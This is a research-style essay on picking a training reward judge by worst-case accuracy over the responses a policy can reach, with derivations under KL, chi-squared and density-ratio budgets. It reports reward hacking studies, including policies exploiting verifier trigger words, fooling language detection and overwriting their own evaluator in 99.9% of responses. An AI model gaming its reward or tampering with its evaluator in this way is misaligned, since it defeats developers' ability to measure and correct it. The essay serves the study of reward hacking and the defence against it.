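# Worst-case accuracy over the responses a policy can reach, as a criterion for choosing a training reward

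## Choosing a judge by its average accuracy

A judge is any model or program whose score serves as the reward when developers train a language model. It can be a reward model (a neural network fitted to human preferences), a general-purpose language model prompted to grade answers, or a verifier, such as a program that runs unit tests on code. Developers often have several candidates and must choose one before training starts. They commonly choose the one with the highest average accuracy, which is the share of test pairs in which the judge gives the better of two responses the higher score. An alternative is worst-case accuracy, which measures how badly the judge could do on the responses that training might realistically lead the model to produce.

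### Training against a judge

The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps. Developers first sample responses from a starting model and collect human evaluations of them, often as a choice between two responses. They then fit a reward model to those evaluations. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well under the reward model. A language model can also supply the preferences instead of people. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this option as scalable but liable to inherit the judging model's biases.

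The policy is the model being trained. Given a prompt x, it produces each possible response y with probability π(y | x). The reference policy, π₀, is the policy before optimization against the judge began, usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions from examples.

With nothing to hold it back, training would push the policy towards whatever response scores highest, however strange. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from π₀. If s(x, y) is the judge's score, the objective that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write down is to maximize, on average over the training prompts,

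E[ s(x, y) ] − λ · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) )

with y drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts weight on responses that π₀ rarely produces. The unit is the nat. A policy that always gives an answer which the reference policy would give once in 1,000 tries has moved ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, on that prompt. The coefficient λ sets the price of moving.

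Best-of-N sampling applies the same pressure without any training. It draws N responses from the reference policy, scores each one with the judge and keeps the one with the highest score. At N = 1 the result is the reference policy itself. Raising N moves the output further from the reference policy, by at most log N − (N − 1)/N nats, which is 1.8 nats at N = 16 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. Wahi (2026) uses this bound in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* to compare best-of-N with other ways of optimizing against a score.

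Both methods select for a high score, which improves quality only to the extent that higher-scoring responses are also better. When they are not, the result can be reward hacking, which the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines as a policy raising its score by exploiting omissions or quirks in the measurement without improving the intended outcome. Wahi describes a case from a production system in which an automatic search rewrote a model's prompt, and the new prompt adopted the vocabulary that the judge scored well. The pass rate for the model's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision at finding defects, which was the actual task, did not change. Keeping whatever scores well is enough to cause this, even if nothing in the system represents the judge's weakness.

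### What average accuracy measures

Measuring a judge takes some source of truth, the oracle. This may be the known answer to a mathematics problem, a set of careful human labels, or a stronger judge that stands in for them. Let q(x, y) be the quality that the oracle assigns. In the definition of Razin and colleagues, with the notation changed, average accuracy is

acc(s) = E[ 1{ sign( s(x, y) − s(x, y′) ) = sign( q(x, y) − q(x, y′) ) } ]

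where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses y and y′ from some distribution D, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces holds and 0 when it does not. It is the share of held-out pairs that the judge orders as the oracle does. A coin flip gets 50%. Nothing in the formula refers to the policy. D is whatever collection of pairs the builders of the test put together, every pair drawn from it weighs the same, and a gross misordering costs no more than a narrow one.

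Average accuracy is popular mostly because it is inexpensive to measure. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats a full training run, followed by a test of the resulting model, as the gold standard for evaluating a reward model, but calls it "prohibitively expensive". Measuring average accuracy takes only a file of labelled pairs, which can be reused for any number of candidates, and one scoring pass per candidate. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. Most prompts had one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing yields 25% on those. The best judge, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1, and the runner-up scored 82.1. General language models with a grading prompt scored a few points lower. The paper treats a good score as necessary but not sufficient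 for successful RLHF.

There is also a sound argument for average accuracy, which is easiest to see at N = 2. Suppose that every response is either correct or incorrect, that a single draw is correct with probability p, and that the judge scores a random correct response above a random incorrect one with probability a. Best-of-2 then returns a correct response with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)a. The gain over a single draw is p(1 − p)(2a − 1), which is positive exactly when a is above one half. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) state the same condition in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. So for a given policy and two draws, the judge's accuracy on such pairs fully determines how often best-of-2 is correct, but it no longer determines best-of-N accuracy as N grows.

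### What an average can hide

Suppose a judge orders every pair correctly except those that include one particular bad response, which the reference policy produces once in 1,000 draws and the judge scores above everything else. On a test that checks random responses one at a time, this flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by 0.1 points. On a test of random pairs, it lowers accuracy by about 0.2 points, to 99.8%, because either response in the pair may be the bad one. In Malik and colleagues' table, two points separate first place from second, so a loss of that size would not change the order at the top.

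Best-of-N returns the bad response whenever it is among the N draws, because no other response can score higher. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^N.

| N | Chance that best-of-N returns the bad response | Upper bound on divergence from the reference policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 8.2 |

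The judge and its test score are the same in every row. A second judge might misorder 5% of pairs, all of them pairs of middling responses, but never score a bad response above a good one. Choosing by average accuracy would select the first judge, which scores 99.8% to the second's 95%. Yet at N = 1,000, using the first judge yields a bad response for 63% of prompts, and using the second yields one for almost none.

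Yano and colleagues show that best-of-N can fail even when no single bad response beats everything. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest score among the correct responses exceeds the highest among the incorrect ones, so for large N the outcome depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions. For example, if a judge's scores are normally distributed, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for correct responses and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for incorrect ones, it orders 87% of correct–incorrect pairs properly. But the incorrect scores are more spread out, so as N grows the top score increasingly belongs to an incorrect response, and the success rate falls towards zero. They estimate that the incorrect maximum catches up after roughly exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)] draws, which is about 3,000 here. A second judge, with both standard deviations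 at 1 and the means 1.5 apart, orders only 86% of pairs properly, yet its success rate rises towards 100%. Choosing by average accuracy would therefore select the first judge, even though the second does better at large N.

Reinforcement learning can amplify a rare error in much the same way, although it has no N. A response that scores well becomes more probable, so it is sampled and rewarded more often. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark of reward hacking with tools on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, a variant of it tuned by reinforcement learning, did so at a rate of 13.9%. The survey treats this as only suggestive, and a single pair of models supports no stronger conclusion.

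### The rise and fall of true quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard measurement of what happens under heavy optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed more human labels than they could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave the policy's responses.

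The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed d(α − βd) under best-of-N and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning, where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it on a run up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence and acted like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

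Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike those on which the proxy was trained. For instance, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were always better might keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy could not cause the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. It would rise at half the rate if the noise varied as much as the gold score.

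One of their results supports using average accuracy. Proxies with equal validation loss, which is also an average over held-out pairs, seemed to withstand optimization about equally well at N = 1,000, regardless of model size and amount of data. They call this evidence weak. The setup also excludes any gap between the gold labels and what people want, and two reward models may share errors that a human would catch.

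*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models. Its proxies reached 60–75% accuracy on validation pairs, which is about the rate at which human annotators typically agree with one another, so the figures would not have looked alarming on a test report. The most recent follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and best-of-N up to 8,192, and varied the number of training comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M. More data therefore raises the peak, but each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the data by a larger factor than the one before.

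### The alternative criterion

The alternative is to rate a judge by its lowest accuracy across all the policies that training could produce within an optimization budget, which limits how far training may move the policy from the reference policy. Accuracy here means the share of a policy's responses that the judge gets right. Of two judges, the one with the higher minimum is preferable. The flawed judge in the one-in-1,000 example would still rank higher under a tiny budget, but would rank lower once the budget allowed the policy to give the bad response often.

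No published study appears to have tested this criterion in full, and it raises three questions. Which responses can training reach from a given reference policy with a given budget? Can developers measure a judge's accuracy on those responses before training, when the ones that matter most may be too rare to appear in an ordinary sample? Would using the criterion change which judge a developer chooses? If worst-case and average accuracy rank real candidates the same way, as the validation-loss result of Gao and colleagues weakly suggests they might, then average accuracy is good enough and easier to measure.

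## Which responses a policy can reach

To compute a worst case, a developer first has to decide which policies to include. The reachable set consists of the policies that training could produce, starting from the reference policy and staying within the optimization budget, together with the responses those policies give. The criterion cannot help a developer choose between judges if the set is so wide that every judge fails or so narrow that every judge passes.

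### The widest and narrowest sets

The widest candidate set contains every policy, whatever strings it outputs. If a judge gets even one response to a prompt wrong, this set includes a policy that always gives that response, and the judge's accuracy on that policy is zero. Any realistic judge gets some response wrong for almost every prompt, so all realistic judges tie at a worst-case accuracy of roughly zero. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports a related result from earlier work, that a reward no policy can hack must be the true reward, up to a change of scale. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows that some reward models score certain meaningless strings above good answers, but this should count against a judge only if training could lead the policy to write such strings.

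Keeping only the strings to which the reference policy gives non-zero probability removes nothing if the policy is a language model. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every token in its vocabulary some positive probability, so every string has a positive probability. A string of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7%, has a probability of about e^−100, or one in 10^43, and still belongs to the set. Some developers forbid the least likely tokens when they sample, which excludes some strings, but a remaining response with a one-in-a-billion probability still counts as much as a common one.

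At the other extreme, the set could contain only the reference policy. Worst-case accuracy then equals average accuracy on the reference policy's responses, where most judges do well. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured six language models that check answers to mathematics problems. On the policy's own answers, their balanced accuracy (the mean of their accuracy on correct answers and on incorrect ones) was between 0.93 and 0.99. All six look safe on this set, but some judges in the study accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on more than half of the problems. When Lyu and colleagues made such strings slightly more common in the policy's output, the policy learned to produce them during training.

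### Budgets on the distance from the reference policy

Other sets fall between these extremes and limit how far a policy may move from the reference policy. The simplest limit is on the density ratio, and requires π(y | x) to be at most N times π₀(y | x) for every response. A response that the reference policy gives once in 1,000 draws can then make up at most N/1,000 of the new policy's output. Best-of-N stays within this limit because the chance that a response of probability p is among the N draws, 1 − (1 − p)^N, never exceeds Np. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the same quantity to bound the KL divergence of best-of-N. The set is a little wider than what best-of-N can reach. At N = 1,000, it includes a policy that always gives the one-in-1,000 response, whereas best-of-1,000 gives that response at most 63% of the time.

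A KL budget limits the average log ratio rather than the largest ratio. Any policy whose density ratio never exceeds N is also within ln N nats, but the converse is false, because a policy within ln N nats can have a ratio far above N on a small share of its responses.

A chi-squared budget limits the average of the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] − 1

with y drawn from π. One enormous ratio can dominate this average even if the policy seldom gives the response concerned. For best-of-N, the bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) imply a chi-squared divergence of at most (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). That is 7.3 at N = 16 and 499 at N = 1,000, while the bound on KL divergence rises only from 1.8 to 5.9 nats.

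The table compares the sets on two hard cases, the one-in-1,000 bad response and a meaningless string with probability e^−100. For each set, it shows the largest share of a policy's output on a single prompt that either response can make up. Each budget is just large enough to guarantee that the set includes best-of-16.

| Reachable set | One-in-1,000 response | Meaningless string | Same set for every judge? |
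|---|---|---|---|
| Every string | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Non-zero probability under the reference policy | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| KL divergence up to 1.84 nats | 36% | 1.9% | Yes |
| Chi-squared divergence up to 7.3 | 8.6% | practically 0 | Yes |
| Density ratio up to 16 | 1.6% | practically 0 | Yes |
| Best-of-16 against one particular judge | up to 1.6% | practically 0 | No |

So a KL budget just large enough to allow best-of-16 also allows a policy that gives the bad response more than 20 times as often as best-of-16 can, and even one whose output is 2% gibberish. The usual training objective averages the divergence over prompts, which loosens the limit further. A policy that is unchanged on 99 prompts in 100 can diverge by 184 nats on the remaining one, enough to produce only gibberish there.

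Laidlaw and colleagues give the main theoretical argument for chi-squared. They observe that designers choose a proxy reward because it tracks the true one on ordinary behaviour. They therefore define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy that gets less true reward than the base policy. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which the proxy is average vehicle speed. Human drivers go faster when traffic flows well, so speed and true reward correlate. In training, however, the self-driving cars learned to raise the average by blocking the on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

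For a language model that gives a single response, their theorem reads

true gain / σ_q ≥ (1/r) · [ score gain / σ_s − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, and σ_q and σ_s are the standard deviations of true quality and of the judge's score over the reference policy's responses. For example, if scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.8, best-of-16 raises the average score by 1.77 standard deviations and the term to subtract is 1.62, so the theorem guarantees some true gain. At N = 32, the score gain is 2.07 and the term to subtract is 2.34. The theorem then no longer guarantees a gain, although true quality may well still be rising.

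The experiments in *Correlated Proxies* support limiting the distance in some way more clearly than they support chi-squared over KL. In the language-model experiment, a large reward model served as the oracle and a smaller one as the judge. The reference policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94, as medians over five runs. That difference of 0.13 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend measuring distance on the situations a policy gets into as well as on its actions. In their simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

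The right distance also depends on what a developer knows about the judge's errors. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies robots that plan by searching against a learned reward. It proves that if the developer knows only how widely the errors vary across the reference distribution, the chi-squared distance gives the exact worst case. A comparable limit based on KL also requires assuming that very large errors are extremely rare, which is hard to justify for a judge that might have a flaw like the one-in-1,000 response. However, most developers penalize and log KL, so it is the easiest distance to compare with real training runs.

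### The path that one judge sets

The sets above depend only on the reference policy and the budget, so they are the same for every candidate judge. Training against a particular judge reaches only a small part of them. Under a KL penalty with coefficient λ, the exact optimum is the exponential tilt, which multiplies each response's probability under π₀ by exp(s(x, y)/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The policies that training passes through on the way to this optimum make up the most realistic reachable set, and the narrowest useful one.

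This path leaves out policies that the judge would steer training away from. Suppose a verifier rejects correct answers in an unfamiliar format. The KL set may include a policy that always uses this format, and the verifier's accuracy on that policy is very low. But training against the verifier would make the format rarer, so the developer would never see that policy. Using a common set can therefore penalize a judge for errors that do little damage in practice.

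Using each judge's own path avoids this problem but makes the comparison less fair. Each judge is then tested on different responses, and the outcome depends on how the developer equalizes the optimization pressure. Using the same λ for every judge doesn't equalize it, because multiplying a judge's scores by ten leaves its average accuracy unchanged but moves the exponential tilt much further. A judge whose scores hardly vary will barely change the policy, so it will appear about as accurate after training as before. Comparing judges at the same KL divergence, or at the same N, removes this artefact. Best-of-N is particularly convenient because its output depends only on how the judge ranks the responses, not on the size of the scores.

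Training against the same judge can also follow different paths. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a judge against which 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses, although the runs differed only in their random seed. The survey also summarizes *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which added one known bias at a time to a judge, such as a preference for certain words or for responses that praise themselves. It tested four biases on two tasks, instruction following and health care. Training exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations, after 68 to 478 steps. A developer who followed only one path per judge could easily rank two judges by luck. A common set of responses is a safer basis for comparison, and past training runs can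 show how large its budget should be.

### What decides whether training finds an error

The most direct evidence on which responses a policy reaches comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program (the verifier) can check every answer. They then added known errors to the verifier and used the faulty version as the reward. Both models began with about 20% of their answers right and reached about 90% when trained with the correct verifier.

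Random errors did little harm. When the verifier accepted a random half of all wrong answers, Qwen ended with a pass@1 (the share of questions answered correctly with a single sample) of 82.2%, against 85.6% with the correct verifier. Errors that depended on a word did far more harm. When the verifier accepted every response containing "Certainly", Qwen levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", pass@1 fell to 0.6%, well below where the model had started. OLMo behaved similarly, with 93.5% for the correct verifier, 54.3% for "Certainly" and 2.0% for "python". The words had different effects because "Certainly" opened an ordinary worked solution, while with "python" the models wrote code they could not run and then made up its output.

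Egashira and colleagues capture this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the average reward for the same question, divided by the standard deviation. The conditional advantage of a trigger is the average advantage, under the correct verifier, of the responses that contain it. It is positive if responses with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse. To see how it matters, they took short phrases that appeared in 5–15% of OLMo's initial responses and trained about 60 separate models, each against a verifier that always accepted one of the phrases. Four of the results show the pattern:

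| Trigger | Share of initial responses | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The model trained with "reason step by" kept repeating the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" was just as bad a sign but less than half as common. It disappeared because most of the correct answers that also earned reward did not contain it. The two phrases with positive conditional advantage became more common as correct work did. The model then received full reward whether or not its answer was right, and it stopped improving.

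Gupta and Joshi summarize this as the drop in pass@1 following the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors without multiplying them, and the four examples do not fit a simple product. "Let me verify" has a slightly negative product and almost no drop in pass@1, while both phrases with positive products have large drops.

How reliably the verifier rewards an error also matters. When it accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training slowed down badly but did not fully collapse, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the error and training went almost as well as with the correct verifier. A plausible explanation is that solving problems earns more reward than exploiting the error once the model solves more than 50% of them in the second case, or more than 80% in the first. A lower error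 rate does not guarantee safety, though. In another experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. Accepting wrong answers on only one side produced fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo.

The most important result for choosing the reachable set comes from comparing policies. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote the word during training, and it improved as if the verifier were correct. The same verifier flaw ruined two policies but did not harm a third, so a judge's worst case is meaningful only relative to a specified reference policy. The experiments use planted errors and one kind of arithmetic, but OLMo3-32B, a larger model, showed the same pattern.

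Lyu and colleagues studied flaws that real judges already have. They defined 14 kinds of answer with no mathematical content, such as the bare string "Thought process:". They defined the exposure of each kind as how often the starting policy produced it times how often the judge accepted it. The base policy gave such answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses. One run started from a policy that had never seen these strings in fine-tuning and used a judge known to be vulnerable. The policy gave 5 such answers in 76,800 responses, and training exploited none of them. A policy that gave only such answers would be about 9.1 nats from the base policy. That is less than the 10 nats or so that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-60,000, so these answers would count as reachable under a KL budget of 10 nats. But 300 steps of reinforcement learning did not reach them, even with no KL penalty.

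To study exploitation, Lyu and colleagues had to add the strings to the policy's fine-tuning data, at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples for each kind. The policy then learned to exploit at least one kind in 12 of 33 training runs. The first kind it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. Predicting that the first would be the kind the judge accepted most often would have been right in 6 of the 12 runs, and predicting the kind the policy produced most often would have been right in 2. The policy exploited a kind only if the judge initially accepted it in at least 0.75% of all responses. This threshold comes from one small model trained for 300 steps, and would probably be lower in a longer run.

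### Behaviour that early samples do not show

Critics can object that training can produce behaviour that has some probability under the reference policy, as every string does, but is too rare to appear in samples from it. Reinforcement learning reinforces only responses it has sampled, so it cannot reach a one-in-a-billion response directly, but it can reach one in steps. Suppose a judge badly over-scores responses that combine two unusual features, and each feature appears independently in one response in 1,000. The combination appears once in a million responses, so a run of 76,800 samples would probably miss it. But if the judge also gives a small bonus for one feature alone, training will make that feature common, and the combination will then appear about once in 1,000 responses.

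Training has moved some policies far from their initial behavior. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Nearly all answers were in English at the start, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language-detection program misclassify its text. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that could overwrite its own evaluator. Its early attempts failed and it stopped trying, but later attempts succeeded, and by the end it overwrote the evaluator in 99.9% of its responses.

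Lyu and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. In some runs a second pattern displaced the first, and in three cases the second pattern's initial exposure had been below the level at which anything took hold in the main runs. Their explanation is that once one pattern fills most of the output, only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can still gain. Exposure in the starting policy therefore predicts the first exploit but is of little use for predicting the next.

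One reply is to allow a larger KL budget. The combination of two features is 13.8 nats from the reference policy, so a budget of 14 nats includes it whatever route training takes, which a simulated path does not guarantee. But the same budget also admits a policy whose output is 14% gibberish, so it has the same problem as the widest set.

A developer can also sample from later checkpoints, treating a partly trained policy as a new reference policy. If every response has one of the two features by then, 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one response with both. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. But each checkpoint comes from training against one particular judge, so candidate judges no longer share a common test. Pooling checkpoints from short runs against every candidate would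 restore one, though it requires some of the training that testing beforehand was meant to avoid.

Samples from stronger models are easier to get, and they can reveal judge errors that the policy will encounter only after it improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones, an example of how a judge's errors change as the models it grades get stronger. But a stronger model's responses can still differ from those a given policy will reach. The stronger model may never write a lone "{", and it may make mistakes too subtle for the policy ever to make. Model families also differ. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which six models were first trained on a set of examples, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two Qwen models then began to hack during reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B, which is of similar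 size, largely did not.

The objection matters more the longer training runs. Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 samples from the starting policy, about 5% of what one training run generates, to find every pattern that could be the first to take hold. This was a favourable test, because fine-tuning had put those patterns into the starting policy. Samples from the reference policy may well be enough for a short run, but in a long one a developer should expect to measure the judge again on fresh samples as the policy changes.

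## Defining worst-case and tail accuracy

The most literal definition of worst-case accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the single worst response in the reachable set. Let e(x, y) be 1 if the judge gets response y to prompt x wrong, and 0 if it gets it right. For example, a verifier is wrong when it accepts an incorrect answer or rejects a correct one. Worst-case accuracy is then the minimum of 1 − e(x, y) over all the responses that some policy in the set can give. A single reachable error makes this minimum zero, however rarely any policy gives that response, so nearly all judges tie at zero, as they do when the reachable set contains every string.

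The criterion therefore compares whole policies. The judge's highest expected error rate on any of them is

W(s) = max E[ e(x, y) ], over all policies π in the reachable set

with x drawn from the training prompts and y from π. Worst-case accuracy is 1 − W(s). A rare error now counts only to the extent that some reachable policy can make it common.

### Exact values under three budgets

The simplest case pools all responses, ignoring which prompt each belongs to. Let e(y) be the judge's error rate on response y, and let p be its average error rate on responses from the reference policy π₀. If w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) is the density ratio, the judge's error rate on policy π is the average of w(y)·e(y) over the reference policy's responses.

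If the budget caps the density ratio at N, this average cannot exceed N times p. A policy that makes every wrong response N times as common, and the right ones correspondingly rarer, attains the limit as long as Np is no more than 1. So

W = min(1, Np)

For p = 2% and N = 16, the worst case is 32%. In finance this quantity is known as conditional value at risk at level 1/N, the average loss over the worst 1/N of outcomes. Here the worst sixteenth of the responses, 6.25% of them, contains all of the 2% that the judge gets wrong, and 2/6.25 is 32%. The same idea covers a loss L that can take any value, such as the size of a scoring error. In that case

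W = min over c of { c + N · E[ max(L − c, 0) ] }

where the average runs over the reference policy's responses. The formula replaces a search over infinitely many policies with a search over one number, c.

Under a KL budget of κ nats, a policy on which the judge errs at rate q must have moved at least

kl(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

from the reference policy. The cheapest way to reach q is to multiply the probability of every wrong response by q/p and that of every right one by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Using different factors for different wrong responses would add divergence without adding errors. W is therefore the largest q for which kl(q ‖ p) fits the budget, and it reaches 1 once κ is at least ln(1/p), which is 3.9 nats for p = 2%. With κ = ln 16 − 15/16, the 1.84 nats of best-of-16, the worst case is about 63.5%.

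This is almost twice the 32% under the density-ratio cap, although both budgets are meant to match best-of-16. The worst policy under the cap makes wrong responses 16 times as common, which uses only 0.64 nats. The KL budget leaves another 1.2 nats, and using them raises the factor from 16 to about 32. KL grows with the logarithm of the factor, so even very large factors use little of the budget. Best-of-16 cannot reach a factor of 32, because it always stays within the density-ratio cap. Even if the judge scored every wrong response above every right one, best-of-16 would return a wrong response only 1 − 0.98^16 = 27.6% of the time.

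For a general loss L, the worst case under a KL budget is

W = min over λ > 0 of { λκ + λ ln E[ exp(L/λ) ] }

again with the average over the reference policy. The worst policy is an exponential tilt of the reference policy, like the optimum of KL-penalized training, except that it tilts towards responses where the judge's loss is high instead of towards those with high scores.

For a chi-squared budget, the increase in the error rate is the average of (w − 1)(e − p) over the reference policy's responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that such an average is at most the product of the two factors' root mean squares. The first is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, and the second is the standard deviation of the error, √(p(1 − p)). So

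W = p + √( χ² · p(1 − p) )

up to a maximum of 1. The value is exact because the policy that multiplies all wrong responses by one factor and all right ones by another turns the inequality into an equality. For p = 2% and the chi-squared budget for best-of-16, which is 7.26, the worst case is 39.7%.

| Error rate on the reference policy | Best-of-16 if the judge scores all its errors highest | Density ratio up to 16 | Chi-squared up to 7.26 | KL up to 1.84 nats |
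|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9% | 16% | 27.8% | 54.7% |
| 2% | 27.6% | 32% | 39.7% | 63.5% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 80% | 63.7% | 78.3% |

At an error rate of 5%, the density-ratio cap gives the highest worst-case accuracy of the three. A policy under the cap can have a KL divergence of up to ln 16 (2.77 nats) from the reference policy, so the cap allows some policies that the KL budget excludes.

A KL penalty during training does little to cap the density ratio. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that if scores range from 0 to R, the optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient λ can have density ratios as large as exp(R/λ), while under a chi-squared penalty they grow only in proportion to R/λ. In one of the paper's examples, the reference policy gives a safe response half the time and a bad response rarely. The judge correctly scores the safe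 response at 0.5 but scores the bad one at 1. If the bad response has a probability of one in 1,000 under the reference policy and λ is 0.08, the KL-penalized optimum gives it about half the time. If the penalty is instead half the chi-squared divergence, with the same coefficient, the optimum gives it about 0.8% of the time.

A trained policy might also keep the density ratio w within a cap of N on almost all responses but exceed it on a few. The hockey-stick divergence, E[ max(w − N, 0) ] over the reference policy's responses, measures this excess. If it equals δ, the error rate is at most Np + δ. Researchers who certify classifiers against tampered inputs use the same bounds. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) credits earlier work with showing that the bounds become exact with the hockey-stick divergences for all N, but adds that these are generally harder to estimate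 than KL. For a single known policy, hypothesis testing gives the exact maximum error rate, a connection that *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) reviews. The error rate is highest when errors fall on the responses with the highest density ratio, and the 27.6% above is this maximum for best-of-16.

### When the worst case ranks judges as the average does

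In all three formulas for right-or-wrong errors, the worst case depends on the judge only through p, and it rises as p rises. A judge that makes fewer errors than another on the reference policy's responses therefore has a lower worst-case error rate under every budget, unless the budget is large enough that both rates reach 100%.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved this for classifiers. They counted each mistake as 1 and each correct answer as 0, and considered every distribution within a given f-divergence of the original. The f-divergences are a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, including KL and chi-squared. Under these conditions, the worst-case error rate ranks classifiers exactly as the ordinary error rate does, as long as the worst-case rate stays below 1. The result also holds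 for finite samples, so a developer who reweights a labelled sample to find each judge's worst case will choose the judge with the best unweighted average on that sample.

This is a serious objection to the criterion, because as defined so far it takes more work than average accuracy and leads to the same choice of reward. Measuring errors on the reference policy's responses instead of on a public benchmark could still change the ranking, but that change would come from the different test data, and the ranking by average accuracy would change in the same way.

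Hu and colleagues blame the right-or-wrong loss and the width of the set, which allows any reweighting within the budget. They propose assuming more about how the distribution can shift. Some assumptions of this kind are easy to justify for a judge used in training, because training changes the responses but not the prompts, and it favours responses that the judge scores highly.

### A budget for every prompt

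A single pool of responses lets the worst-case distribution change how often each prompt appears, which no policy can do. If the density-ratio cap applies to each prompt separately, and p(x) is the judge's error rate on the reference policy's responses to prompt x, the worst case becomes

W = E[ min(1, N · p(x)) ]

averaged over prompts. Suppose judge A is always wrong on 4% of prompts and always right on the others, while judge B is wrong on 2% of the responses to every prompt. B has the better average, 98% against 96%. With N = 16, A's worst case is still 4%, because no policy can make A wrong on the prompts where it is always right. B's worst case is 32%, because a policy can make its errors 16 times as common on every prompt. The ranking reverses as soon as N exceeds 2. Under a KL budget of 1.84 nats per prompt, A stays at 4% and B rises to 63.5%.

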